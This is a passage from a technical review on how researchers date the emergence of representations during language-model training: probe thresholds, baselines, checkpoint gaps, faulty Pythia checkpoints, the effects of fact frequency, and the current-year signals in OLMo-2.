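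Each date also depends on smaller choices. A score of 0.25 is more than four standard errors above chance with 400 test prompts but fewer than two with 50, so a cautious researcher using 50 would wait for the 20-billion-token checkpoint. Raising the arrival mark from 90% to 95% moves the arrival date from 67 to 300 billion tokens.

The dates of the halfway point and the arrival also depend on when training ends. If this run had continued to 4 trillion tokens and reached 0.90, the halfway point would be 0.53, and the run would cross it at 67 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, even though the early part of the curve would be the same. This makes it awkward to use these dates to compare Pythia with the much longer OLMo runs.

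A fixed threshold avoids this problem. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed OLMo-2 1B through its first 36,000 steps, or about 76 billion tokens. The probes had to tell apart two versions of a sentence. The formation date was the first checkpoint at which their accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70. The table also gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains.

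| What differs between the two versions | Example | Words-only accuracy | Formation date (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| A positive or negative adjective | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| A mild word that makes an act right or wrong | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
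| Correct or incorrect grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

But the 0.70 threshold is less than halfway from chance to the final score for the morally loaded words and about three quarters of the way for grammar, which explains part of the gap between steps 1,000 and 6,000. The dates are also imprecise. For the mild words, Reblitz-Richardson split the same 200 sentence pairs into training and test sets in four different ways and got dates of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps.

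### Choosing the baseline

Chance accuracy depends on which answers count as possible. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses prompts that assign tasks to six entities and then ask for one entity's task. The tasks came from a pool of 25, so a random guess from the whole pool is right 4% of the time, while a random guess among the six tasks in the prompt is right 16.7% of the time. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the probe's accuracy was 9.6 times the 4% baseline but only 2.3 times the 16.7% baseline.

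They use the second as their main baseline because a probe could reach 16.7% just by detecting which tasks the prompt mentions, without knowing which entity has which task. The choice of baseline can change the estimated date. Suppose the six boxes in the invented example also came from a pool of 25. The score of 0.17 at 2 billion tokens would then be far above 0.04, and the first rise would move from 8 billion tokens to 2 billion or earlier.

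Chance is often too low a baseline. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the words-only classifier scored 0.86 on the morally loaded sentences, so the probe passed the 0.70 threshold while still scoring below that classifier. The four formation dates also follow the order of the words-only scores exactly. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the date at step 1,000 shows when loaded words became easy to separate from neutral ones, and the order of the dates can't show when the model began to combine words into a moral judgement.

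Reblitz-Richardson got better evidence from a harder test, fitting the probe to three kinds of mild-word sentence and testing it on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. The words-only classifier scored about 0.60 on this test. The probe reached 0.67 by step 2,000 and levelled off near 0.82 by about step 9,000. For places and dates, the corresponding baseline would be a probe on static word embeddings.

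### Censored dates and gaps between checkpoints

If a score is already above the threshold at the first checkpoint examined, the representation formed at some unknown earlier point. That checkpoint gives only an upper bound on the date, which statisticians call left-censored. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints, starting at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. At that first checkpoint, the probes already scored at least 0.990 for every size, on a measure where chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The information was therefore decodable by then, but these results can't show in which size it became decodable first. Testing Pythia's earlier checkpoints could narrow the date, with step 0 as a control.

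If a score has not reached the threshold by the last checkpoint, the representation may form later or not at all.

A researcher can date the score's crossing of the threshold only to the interval between two checkpoints. Xun's last two checkpoints, at steps 64,000 and 143,000, are 166 billion tokens apart, more than half of the training run. A steady rise over that interval would appear as one jump.

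Reblitz-Richardson describes the rise in accuracy for morally loaded words as step-like, but only when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Even at that spacing, the rise took more than one interval, with accuracy going from 0.59 at step 0 to 0.73 at step 1,000 and 0.94 at step 4,000. A graph's scale can also mislead. The invented curve completes 90% of its rise in the first 22% of training, so it looks like an early jump on a linear axis and a steadier climb on a logarithmic one.

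Wide gaps between checkpoints can also hide a change that later reverses. Early in training, Pythia-160M falls below chance on a test of which of two named people receives an object. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 reports that the released checkpoints are too far apart to follow this dip. The retrained model has a checkpoint every 50 steps in this period, and it scores lowest at step 2,850. The original run may have dipped at a slightly different step.

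### Steps, tokens and progress

Model developers label checkpoints mainly by training step. To convert steps to tokens, multiply the number of steps by the number of tokens in each batch:

| Model | Tokens per step | Tokens by step 1,000 | Step at 300B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2.1M | 2.1B | 143,000 |
| First OLMo | About 4M | About 4B | Roughly 70,000 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2.1M | 2.1B | 143,000 |
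| OLMo-2 7B | 4.2M | 4.2B | 71,500 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 8.4M | 8.4B | 36,000 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 4.2M | 4.2B | 71,500 |

Published conversions from training steps to tokens are sometimes wrong. Reblitz-Richardson puts the last main-stage checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B at about 10 trillion tokens, but Ai2 trained that stage on 5.93 trillion. Converting steps in older Pythia studies also requires care, because EleutherAI used batches of 4 million tokens for three model sizes in the first version of the suite.

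Some researchers give dates as a percentage of training. He et al. found that Pythia's readout, the set of learned vectors that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token, reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. That is about 1 to 3.4 billion tokens in Pythia, but the same percentages of OLMo-2 7B's main stage would be 16 to 43 billion.

Two models trained on the same number of tokens may not have made equal progress. He and colleagues trained three small models, each with 31 million parameters, from the same starting weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the same order. The models differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1, or 4 times the normal value. With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier and the models' answers caught up sooner with what a probe could decode, but the final loss hardly changed.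 So models with the same training text and nearly the same loss can have different formation dates.

He and colleagues trained each of these models only once. The effect they found mainly concerns dates based on a model's answers, because a probe bypasses the readout. But the suites also differ in their training text, and a billion tokens of the Pile may mention Nairobi at a different rate than a billion tokens of web pages. Comparing the order of events within each run is often safer than comparing token counts between runs. For example, researchers can check whether countries become decodable before cities' positions within them.

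### When probe accuracy stops rising

Probe accuracy can't go above 1, and once it levels off, or saturates, it may no longer reflect changes in the representation. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, accuracy on morally loaded words was 0.94 at step 4,000 and 0.95 at step 36,000, so it barely changed during almost 90% of the period studied.

To look for later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to break the probe. If $h$ is a layer's activity and $A$ is the probe's accuracy, the critical noise is

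$$\sigma^* = \min \{\sigma : A(h + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which Reblitz-Richardson raised in steps from 0.1 to 100. A representation with low critical noise is fragile, because a little noise is enough to make the two kinds of sentence hard to tell apart.

Critical noise depends on the size of the activations. If every activation in a layer halves, half as much noise will break the probe, even though the layer holds the same information. Averaged over the layers, critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, a large drop that accuracy didn't show. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same average size at every checkpoint, critical noise rose from 13.8 to 15.0 instead of falling.

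Reblitz-Richardson treats this as a problem for comparing layers but still considers the raw values safe for comparing checkpoints at a single layer. That seems too generous, since rescaling also removed the change over time. The rescaled measure shows little sign that the representation of loaded words changed after step 4,000.

The measure did detect a difference in another experiment. Reblitz-Richardson further trained copies of the step-1,000 model on fables and fairy tales, on Darwin's writings, or on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three cases. After rescaling, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements, 1.75 for the tales and 1.87 for Darwin. So models with similar probe accuracy can differ in fragility, but the evidence is thin, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the tales and the statements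 runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

Xun also found that the part of the activations along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times during training, while the probe's score stayed saturated at 0.990 or above. This is again a raw size, so general growth in the activations could explain some of the increase.

Neither study tested places or dates. For maps, a simpler remedy is a measure with more room to rise, such as how accurately places are ordered within each country.

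### Faulty checkpoints

Faulty checkpoint files can also produce strange dates. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an audit of the public files for Pythia-2.8B, found that in two of the standard version's file formats, every checkpoint has the same weights, so a representation would seem complete at step 0. In a third format, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint at the same step.

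*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) reports different faults in the same model's checkpoints. The files for steps 54,000 to 64,000 held the final weights, so a curve plotted across checkpoints would jump to its final value at step 54,000 and fall back at step 65,000. The same outdated file also appeared at 77 checkpoints.

EleutherAI's model card for Pythia-70M doesn't mention faulty checkpoints in the suite. According to the audit, which was done with EleutherAI's help, EleutherAI is fixing the corrupt files. Researchers using Pythia-2.8B should therefore record which version of the files they downloaded. Results for the finished model are less affected, because the repeated weights are those of a finished or nearly identical model.

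Ravulapalli and Chadha left Pythia-2.8B out of their study. Xun detected the corruption by computing a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for each checkpoint and checking whether any two matched. This method would miss the copies of the deduplicated model, because they do change from step to step. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) excludes a defective checkpoint from another size, Pythia-1B, at step 116,000.

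The files for the deduplicated Pythia-2.8B are intact, but the model was probably trained on the standard Pile. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested whether the model shows statistical traces of the order of its training text. It found very strong evidence of a match with the standard Pile (a p-value of about $10^{-60}$) and none with the deduplicated one. In the audit, repeating the start of training on the standard Pile also consistently gave weights slightly closer to the published ones than repeating it on the deduplicated version. To count how often "Nairobi" had appeared by a given checkpoint, a researcher should probably search the standard Pile.

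## Knowledge of places during OLMo and Pythia training

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of when during training a map of places becomes decodable in Pythia or OLMo, which would mean fitting latitude and longitude probes at a series of checkpoints. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted theirs only to finished models. Testing many checkpoints is feasible, since *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through 105 versions of OLMo-3, 100 of them from the main stage of training.

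The existing evidence is indirect. Some comes from coordinate probes on Pythia models of different sizes. The rest mostly concerns which facts about places OLMo can reproduce at successive checkpoints and how often they appear in the training text.

### Coordinate probes on Pythia models of different sizes

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) comes closest to the direct test. It repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's procedure on the same world places, putting each name in the question "Where is X in the world?" In fully trained Pythia models, R-squared rose consistently with size, and even very small language models produced a recognisable map.

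All Pythia sizes train on the same text, so this comparison shows the effect of extra parameters but not of extra training. Larger models also have longer vectors, which give the probe more numbers to work with. To check whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues joined each vector to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This control is weak because the copy adds no new information. A ridge probe on the doubled vector is mathematically the same as one on the original vector with half the penalty.

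Their comparison of country-name counts with the probe's errors is more relevant to timing. They searched 3.5 million text samples from the Pile for country names and found 15 million mentions. The probe's errors were smaller for places in frequently mentioned countries, but the correlation was mild, and it was not statistically significant for the smallest model.

The true effect of frequency may be larger than this. Barenholtz's results suggest that such probes mostly recognise a place's country. If so, the error also depends on the country's size, because every place in Luxembourg is close to the country's average position, while a place in Brazil can be more than 1,000 kilometres from Brazil's. Large countries also tend to be mentioned more often, which would partly hide the benefit of frequency. The counts are also coarse, because Godey and colleagues counted countries instead of individual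 places to avoid errors such as confusing the Swiss town of Fully with the English word. A capital and a remote village in the same country therefore get the same count.

Larger Pythia models had smaller errors on every continent, but the errors became more unequal across countries. For example, if the errors in two countries fall from 10 and 20 degrees to 4 and 12, the gap between them shrinks, but the second country's error goes from twice the first's to three times. Longer training could have the same effect, which is a reason to report scores by country as well as the overall R-squared.

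### When OLMo-7B gives the right answer

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the April 2024 version of OLMo-7B through 40 checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The headquarters of Zillow are in the city of" and checked whether its most probable next token was the first token of the correct answer. The 160 facts belong to ten relations, which they sorted into location and name groups.

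| Relation | Group | Facts | Average count per name in a text corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to official language | Location | 14 | 189,666 |
| Country to capital | Location | 19 | 128,528 |
| City to country | Location | 14 | 97,641 |
| Food to country | Location | 17 | 73,285 |
| Landmark to city | Location | 17 | 65,574 |
| Company to headquarters city | Location | 20 | 43,524 |
| Athlete to sport | Location | 12 | 31,585 |
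| Company to chief executive | Name | 17 | 4,317 |
| Film to director | Name | 17 | 643 |
| Book to author | Name | 13 | 529 |

Accuracy first reached 0.8 at step 25,000 (about 105 billion tokens) for the location group and at step 70,000 (about 293 billion tokens) for the name group. Pythia's entire training run is only slightly longer than 293 billion tokens. Both steps are imprecise because the checkpoints are 21 billion tokens apart. The name group also has only 47 facts, so a difference of two or three answers can change the step at which it reaches 0.8.

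Hakimi and colleagues suggest that people's names take longer to learn because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent locations, which makes it harder to pick the right one. A simpler explanation could be frequency, since in their own counts the average location occurs 46 times as often as the average person. Only the ratio is informative, because the counts themselves are far too low for a corpus of trillions of tokens. By comparison, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, count 6.8 million mentions of Luxembourg alone in OLMo-2's training text.

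The "location" label is also loose, because the answer in two of the seven relations is a language or a sport. These two relations were among the quickest to learn. Official languages were the first relation to reach 100%, at step 20,000. Sports came early despite having the lowest counts in the group, probably because the 12 athletes share only four sports, which makes the answer easy to guess. Without these two relations, the location group would probably reach 0.8 later.

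The choice of facts also affects the dates. Hakimi and colleagues kept a fact only if the finished model gave the right first token a probability above 75%. They also tested ten wordings of each relation on that model and kept the best. The final accuracy is therefore close to 100%, and the dates apply to facts the model ends up knowing very well, such as the capital of Canada or the city of the Eiffel Tower. Most places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset are less famous, and the model may learn many of them much later or never.

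Most importantly, this study measures the model's answers, not whether it represents coordinates. A model can complete "Nairobi is part of the country of" because it has learned to associate "Nairobi" with "Kenya", without any information about where either is. A probe might also locate Nairobi at a checkpoint where the model still ranks another country above Kenya.

Hakimi and colleagues also recorded whether the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens. For official languages, it was in the top ten for every fact at the first checkpoint, after about 21 billion tokens. They conclude that the model recognises the correct answers early and needs more training to rank them. But the 14 countries in this relation have only 12 languages between them, so a model that listed common languages after any country's name would get most of the right answers into its top ten.

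Other evidence suggests that Pythia and OLMo learn this kind of knowledge at a similar point relative to other abilities. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 91 small tasks, two of which ask for a country's capital or its currency. The models included three sizes of Pythia, three of OLMo-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold, and the average rank correlation between models was 0.81. Copying came first, and simple world knowledge came after logic tasks and extracting facts from a passage, but before arithmetic with several steps.

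The similarity held only for fixed thresholds. When Liu and colleagues dated each task by when the model reached a fraction of its own best score, the order was no longer consistent. Their prompts also begin with solved examples, so an early checkpoint can fail the capitals task because it can't yet use the examples, even if it has learned the capitals.

### Attention heads and subject features

Hakimi and colleagues studied how OLMo-7B produces its answers by tracing back through the layers from each predicted token, keeping only the parts of the model that contributed more than a set amount. They applied this method to the model's 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer. They classed a head as general if it contributed across whole sentences, and as specialised if it contributed mainly to names, to the answers of one relation, or to a single answer.

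At the first checkpoint 113 heads were active, and 94 of them were general, meaning they contribute to almost everything. In the finished model 423 were active, including 233 general heads, 78 tied to one relation and 99 tied to a single answer. So the model first relied on general heads, and specialised heads became active later.

The set of heads tied to single answers changed a great deal. Even at the last checkpoint before the end, its overlap with the finished model's set was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. Two sets of 99 heads with that overlap would share 33. Hakimi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heads are constantly reassigned. However, the last of their 40 checkpoints is at 838 billion tokens and the model trained on about 2.7 trillion, so the heads had most of the run left to change.

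These findings aren't specific to geography. The location and name groups gave nearly the same pattern of heads, so Hakimi and colleagues combined them. The tracing method can't be used on Pythia because it requires attention and the feed-forward step to run in sequence, and Pythia's layers compute them in parallel.

Another group of researchers studied Pythia-12B during training using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into many separate features. They searched for features that match subject categories, including geography and history, and expected these to become more numerous and more specific as training went on. A geography feature can be equally active for questions about Kenya and Norway, so it doesn't help a probe tell where either country is. Similarly, a history feature need not distinguish 1066 from 1945. The appearance of these features would show when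 the model separates geography from chemistry, which could be long before it separates Nairobi from Mombasa.

### Linear relations and how often names appear together

The closest link between stored facts and the training text comes from a study of linear relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters. A relation is a set of pairs, such as countries and their largest cities. The study examined whether a simple linear formula can replace the calculation the model uses to get from one member of a pair to the other.

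Take the prompt "The largest city in Kenya is". Let $s$ be the vector at "Kenya" in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the vector at the end of the prompt in the last layer, from which the model predicts "Nairobi". The formula is

$$o \approx W s + b .$$

To find the matrix $W$, the researchers calculate how each entry of $o$ changes when they slightly change each entry of $s$, and average over a few countries. The constant $b$ makes up the remaining difference between $Ws$ and $o$. $W$ comes from the model's own calculation, unlike the weights of a coordinate probe, which are learned from labels that the researcher supplies.

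The next step tests whether the formula describes something the model uses. Suppose we want the model to answer "Lagos" instead of "Nairobi". If the formula is right, we can run it backwards to find the change in the vector for Kenya that should produce this:

$$\Delta s = W^{+} (o_{\text{Lagos}} - o_{\text{Nairobi}}),$$

where $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. We add $\Delta s$ to the vector at "Kenya" and let the model continue. If it now answers "Lagos", the edit has worked. The causality score of a relation is the share of such edits that work.

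The researchers then counted how often the two members of each pair appeared together in the exact batches OLMo had trained on up to each of eight checkpoints. Relations whose pairs had appeared together more often had higher causality scores, with a correlation of 0.82.

The researchers also found approximate thresholds. In OLMo-7B, relations consistently took a linear form once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Passing it makes a linear form very likely, but some relations became linear with fewer co-occurrences. The researchers could also use the quality of a finished model's linear relations to estimate how often a term had appeared in its training text, even for a model with different training data.

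A threshold like this turns a difference in frequency into a difference in formation time. OLMo's training text is shuffled, so the number of co-occurrences grows at a roughly steady rate. If a relation's pairs co-occur $r$ times per billion tokens and the threshold is $c$, the relation passes it after

$$T = \frac{c}{r} \text{ billion tokens.}$$

The rates in this table are invented.

| Relation | Co-occurrences per billion tokens | OLMo-7B reaches 1,000 | OLMo-1B reaches 4,000 |
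|---|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 100 | 10B tokens | 40B tokens |
| Company to chief executive | 4 | 250B tokens | 1,000B tokens |
| Minor novel to author | 0.25 | 4,000B tokens | 16,000B tokens |

The most common relation passes the threshold in the first 1% of OLMo-7B's training, and the next most common after about 10%. The rarest would need more text than either model trained on. The smaller model needs four times as many co-occurrences, so each relation takes four times as much text to form in it, even though both models see the text in the same order.

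A rate of 100 per billion tokens is plausible for countries. Luxembourg is mentioned 6.8 million times in a corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens, or about 1,700 times per billion. A country mentioned that often would reach a rate of 100 if one mention in 17 came near the name of its largest city. This relation would then already be past the threshold in a study whose first checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens.

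The same arithmetic may help explain why Pythia has less knowledge of places than models with longer training. GPT-J also trained on the Pile, so its threshold of 2,000 co-occurrences is the best available guess for the larger Pythia models. To reach that threshold within Pythia's 300 billion tokens, a relation's pairs must co-occur about 7 times per billion tokens. To reach OLMo-7B's threshold of 1,000 within the 2.46 trillion tokens of its main run, they need to co-occur only 0.4 times per billion. Many relations could therefore take a linear form in OLMo-7B but not in Pythia, though nobody seems to have checked this on Pythia's checkpoints.

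These thresholds apply to averages over a whole relation, so they are weak evidence about any one city. An average of 1,000 co-occurrences over 20 pairs could mean that one famous pair has co-occurred 19,050 times and the other 19 only 50 times each.

A linear relation between countries and cities can take Kenya to Nairobi and Norway to Oslo without placing Kenya nearer to Tanzania than to Norway, so it doesn't amount to a map. Coordinates may also depend on different co-occurrence counts than linear relations do. If geography works like the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues studied, which survived without any associations between months, Nairobi's position could become decodable from its association with hundreds of words, even if none of them has appeared beside it 1,000 times. A map could then form well before the model's linear relations do.

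### Whether it matters when the mentions come

According to the study that found the thresholds, co-occurrences count equally whenever they happen in training. This is hard to check with public checkpoints because, for any one relation, the number of co-occurrences and the amount of training rise together. A higher score at a later checkpoint could be due to either.

One can compare relations that reach the same co-occurrence count at different points in training. In the invented example, the country relation reaches 1,000 co-occurrences at 10 billion tokens and the company relation at 250 billion. If both become linear at that count, the extra 240 billion tokens of general training apparently made no difference. But the two relations differ in more than frequency. One might have fewer possible answers or more regular wording. A clean test would present the same facts equally often at different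 points in training. Experiments that insert facts into training come closer to this. Ai2's *studying how models learn* describes popular facts as crossing a "learnability threshold" through repeated exposure.

*LMEnt* (2025) offers some support for the claim. It divides training into intervals of 20,000 steps. For each interval, it counts the passages that mention both a fact's subject and its answer, and records which facts the model learned or forgot. The rate at which the model learned facts did not follow the learning-rate schedule. This is somewhat surprising, since the learning rate falls during training and each later passage changes the weights less. If the model had learned much less from late mentions than from early ones, its rate of learning facts should have fallen with the learning rate.

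Forgetting is a problem for any theory based only on a running total, because the total never goes down. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) further trained finished models, including OLMo, on documents with updated facts. The models learned new facts about frequently mentioned countries and cities in the first few passes through the documents, then partly forgot them. They learned little about rarely mentioned ones and never learned some of the facts. In a longer experiment of up to 100 passes with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though the model's prediction error on the documents never went back up.

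So the same new passages can have different effects depending on what the model already knows, and more repetitions can coincide with worse recall. This shows that a count alone can't predict what a model knows at every stage. It doesn't refute the thresholds, which come from ordinary pretraining on varied text. That is very different from training 100 times on a small set of documents, and recalling an updated fact may also require the model to override an old one.

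### Comparing countries by size

Chan and colleagues tested the role of frequency by changing it. Their main example is the question of which of two countries is larger. A model can compare the countries' areas, choose the name it has seen more often, or always choose the name in the same position in the prompt. Brazil is larger than France, but France has about three times as many mentions in OLMo-2's training text, so a model that relies on frequency will choose France.

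Across countries, the logarithms of area and name frequency have a correlation of 0.62. If both follow a bell curve on that scale, the country with the more frequent name is also the larger one in about 71% of pairs. A model could therefore score well above chance by choosing the more frequent name, without encoding any areas.

At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicts which country the language model will choose. It uses

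$$\log \frac{\text{count}_t(e_1)}{\text{count}_t(e_2)} \quad \text{and} \quad \log \frac{v(e_1)}{v(e_2)},$$

along with a constant that captures a preference for one position. Here $\text{count}_t$ is the number of mentions of a country up to step $t$, and $v$ is its true area. They then removed each of the three parts in turn. The part whose removal made the predictions worst was the one that best explained the model's choices at that checkpoint.

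Models with 163 million parameters were trained on 1.1 billion tokens of OLMo-2's training text, with added sentences stating which of two countries is larger. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the models first chose the country that appeared more often, then chose by position, and began to choose by actual area around step 2,500. With 1%, they went directly from choosing by frequency to choosing correctly, and with 0.01% or none, they never learned the task. Choosing by frequency peaked at step 200 in every case.

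Chan and colleagues then selected text in which all countries appear about equally often. This made the early preference for frequent names much weaker. When they also balanced the added sentences, the preference almost disappeared and the models learned the correct comparison soonest. Because they set the frequencies themselves, this is better causal evidence than a correlation across existing checkpoints. However, the added sentences used the same wording and countries as the test questions, so the small models may have memorised some comparisons instead of learning areas.

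The same three phases appeared in OLMo-2 32B, which had no added sentences. Chan and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints of each OLMo-2 size on nine kinds of comparison and found the phases in the same order, though not every phase appeared for every task and size.

The effect of frequency on answers therefore depends on the stage of training. At first, frequency pulls the model towards the better-known country whether or not that is correct. This can be true even if the thresholds for linear relations stay the same throughout training, because the thresholds concern how the model encodes a relation, while these experiments test which answer it chooses. The pull never disappeared completely in the small models, which at the end of training were still more accurate when the larger country was also mentioned more often.

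## The current year in OLMo-2 checkpoints

The current year depends on a document's date, unlike a fixed fact such as Nairobi's latitude. OLMo-2's training text comes from many years, so no single current year fits all of it. A model could still encode the present, and in more than one way. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that two versions of the current year appear at different points in OLMo-2's training.

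### Two ways to measure the current year

The associative year depends on verb tense. A model that has to continue "In 1960 there" will usually choose "was" or "were", while after "In 2045 there" it will usually choose "will". Let $p_y(\text{past})$ be the total probability of "was" and "were" when the prompt names year $y$, and $p_y(\text{future})$ the total for "is", "are" and "will". The associative year is the first year in a chosen range, such as 1950 to 2050, for which

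$$p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future}).$$

The present tense counts as future because English often uses it for planned events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Year in the prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 2022 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
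| 2023 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

The associative year here is 2023, but the two totals are almost equal for 2022. Moving 0.02 of probability from "was" to "will" would make 2022 the associative year, so a one-year difference between two checkpoints can come from a very small change in the model.

The definition can also give a year for a model that has learned nothing about time. If all five words are equally likely, the associative year is 1950, the first year in the range, because three of the words count as future and two as past.

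The declarative year is the year the model gives when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues used unfinished text such as "Today, the year is" for models that have not yet learned to answer questions, and requests such as "As of today, what is the year?" for the others. They took the model's most probable answer to each of ten prompts and averaged the years.

The associative year is a good estimate of when a model's training text ends. Across 13 models without instruction training, its average error was 0.85 years. For the deduplicated Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, whose training text ends in September 2020, the associative year was 2020, 2020 and 2019. Other sentence openings gave consistent results, as did sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019". However, the method can fail when the prompt includes months. In that test, OLMo-2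 7B switched tense only at January 2029, five years after the stated end of its training text.

### The two years during training

The table covers OLMo-2's two pretraining stages and then supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses.

| Model | After | Associative year | Declarative year | Standard deviation across prompts | Probability of the stated year |
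|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | First stage | 2021 | 2015 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| 1B | Second stage | 2023 | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% |
| 1B | Fine-tuning | Little changed | 2023 | 0.0 | 60.0% |
| 7B | First stage | 2022 | 2016 | 3.7 | 5.0% |
| 7B | Second stage | 2024 | 2016 | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| 7B | Fine-tuning | Little changed | 2023 | 0.0 | 52.5% |

The associative year was also steady across the checkpoints within each stage. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage and between 2023 and 2024 in the second. The 7-billion-parameter model was similarly stable.

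The associative year was apparently already in its usual range at the first checkpoint tested, so these results give only an upper bound on when it formed. Ai2's extra early checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter model could narrow this down if researchers also check the probabilities from which each year is derived, since an untrained model can produce a meaningless 1950.

The declarative year settled on 2023 only with fine-tuning. Part of this change could come from the prompts, because the researchers switched from unfinished text to requests at the same point. Another experiment avoided this problem by using the same requests to test eight models. The researchers made these by fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter model on eight versions of the same data, with every year in each version shifted by a fixed amount. The declarative year followed the shift exactly in seven models and was one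 year off in the eighth.

In another version, they removed every fine-tuning example that contained a number of 1,000 or more. This model gave a year for nine of the ten prompts, always 2021, while a model fine-tuned on the full data gave 2023. So fine-tuning without explicit years was enough to make the model answer consistently with a recent year. The pretrained model must already have held some information about the present that the earlier prompts did not elicit.

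### Comparing the shift with the training data

To test whether the data could explain the jump in the associative year between stages, van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and verbs in a sample of each stage's text. They counted matches for the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs and, separately, any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then applied the definition of the associative year to the counts.

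| Source | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

All four moved later. The researchers also compared the tense probabilities for every year from 1950 to 2050 using cross-entropy, which is lower when two sets of probabilities agree more closely. The cross-entropy between the models and the exact-phrase counts was 0.34 to 0.36. A baseline that used only the overall frequency of each tense was worse, with cross-entropy higher by 0.28 to 0.40 in the first stage and 0.12 to 0.19 in the second. The looser counts matched the models less well, at 0.61 to 0.78, but also beat their own baseline.

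The associative year depends on the balance of tenses used for each year, not simply on which year is most common in the text. The most common year after the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. Suppose that a corpus has 40 sentences beginning "In 2021 there is" or "In 2021 there will be", and 30 beginning "In 2021 there was". The present and future tenses together are then more common than the past tense for 2021. If the developers add 20 sentences from 2023 that describe 2021 in the past tense, the past tense becomes more common and the associative year moves later.

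The learning rate also starts to fall at the stage boundary. To test the effect of this, Walsh and colleagues trained OLMo-2 7B for another 50 billion tokens on the first-stage mix while lowering the learning rate in the same way. The average score on a set of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0, so a model can change at this point without new kinds of data. But the associative year also moved later in the counts, which have no learning rate. The data is therefore the more likely cause of the shift, though we can't confirm this from the checkpoints alone because the data and the learning rate changed together. Measuring the associative year after the extra run on the first-stage mix would test this directly.

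The second stage may also contain text newer than the cutoff used in the comparison. Van Adrichem and colleagues put the end of OLMo-2's text at December 2023, but the second-stage mix includes questions and answers from a copy of the Stack Exchange forums dated September 2024, so an associative year of 2024 is not necessarily too late.

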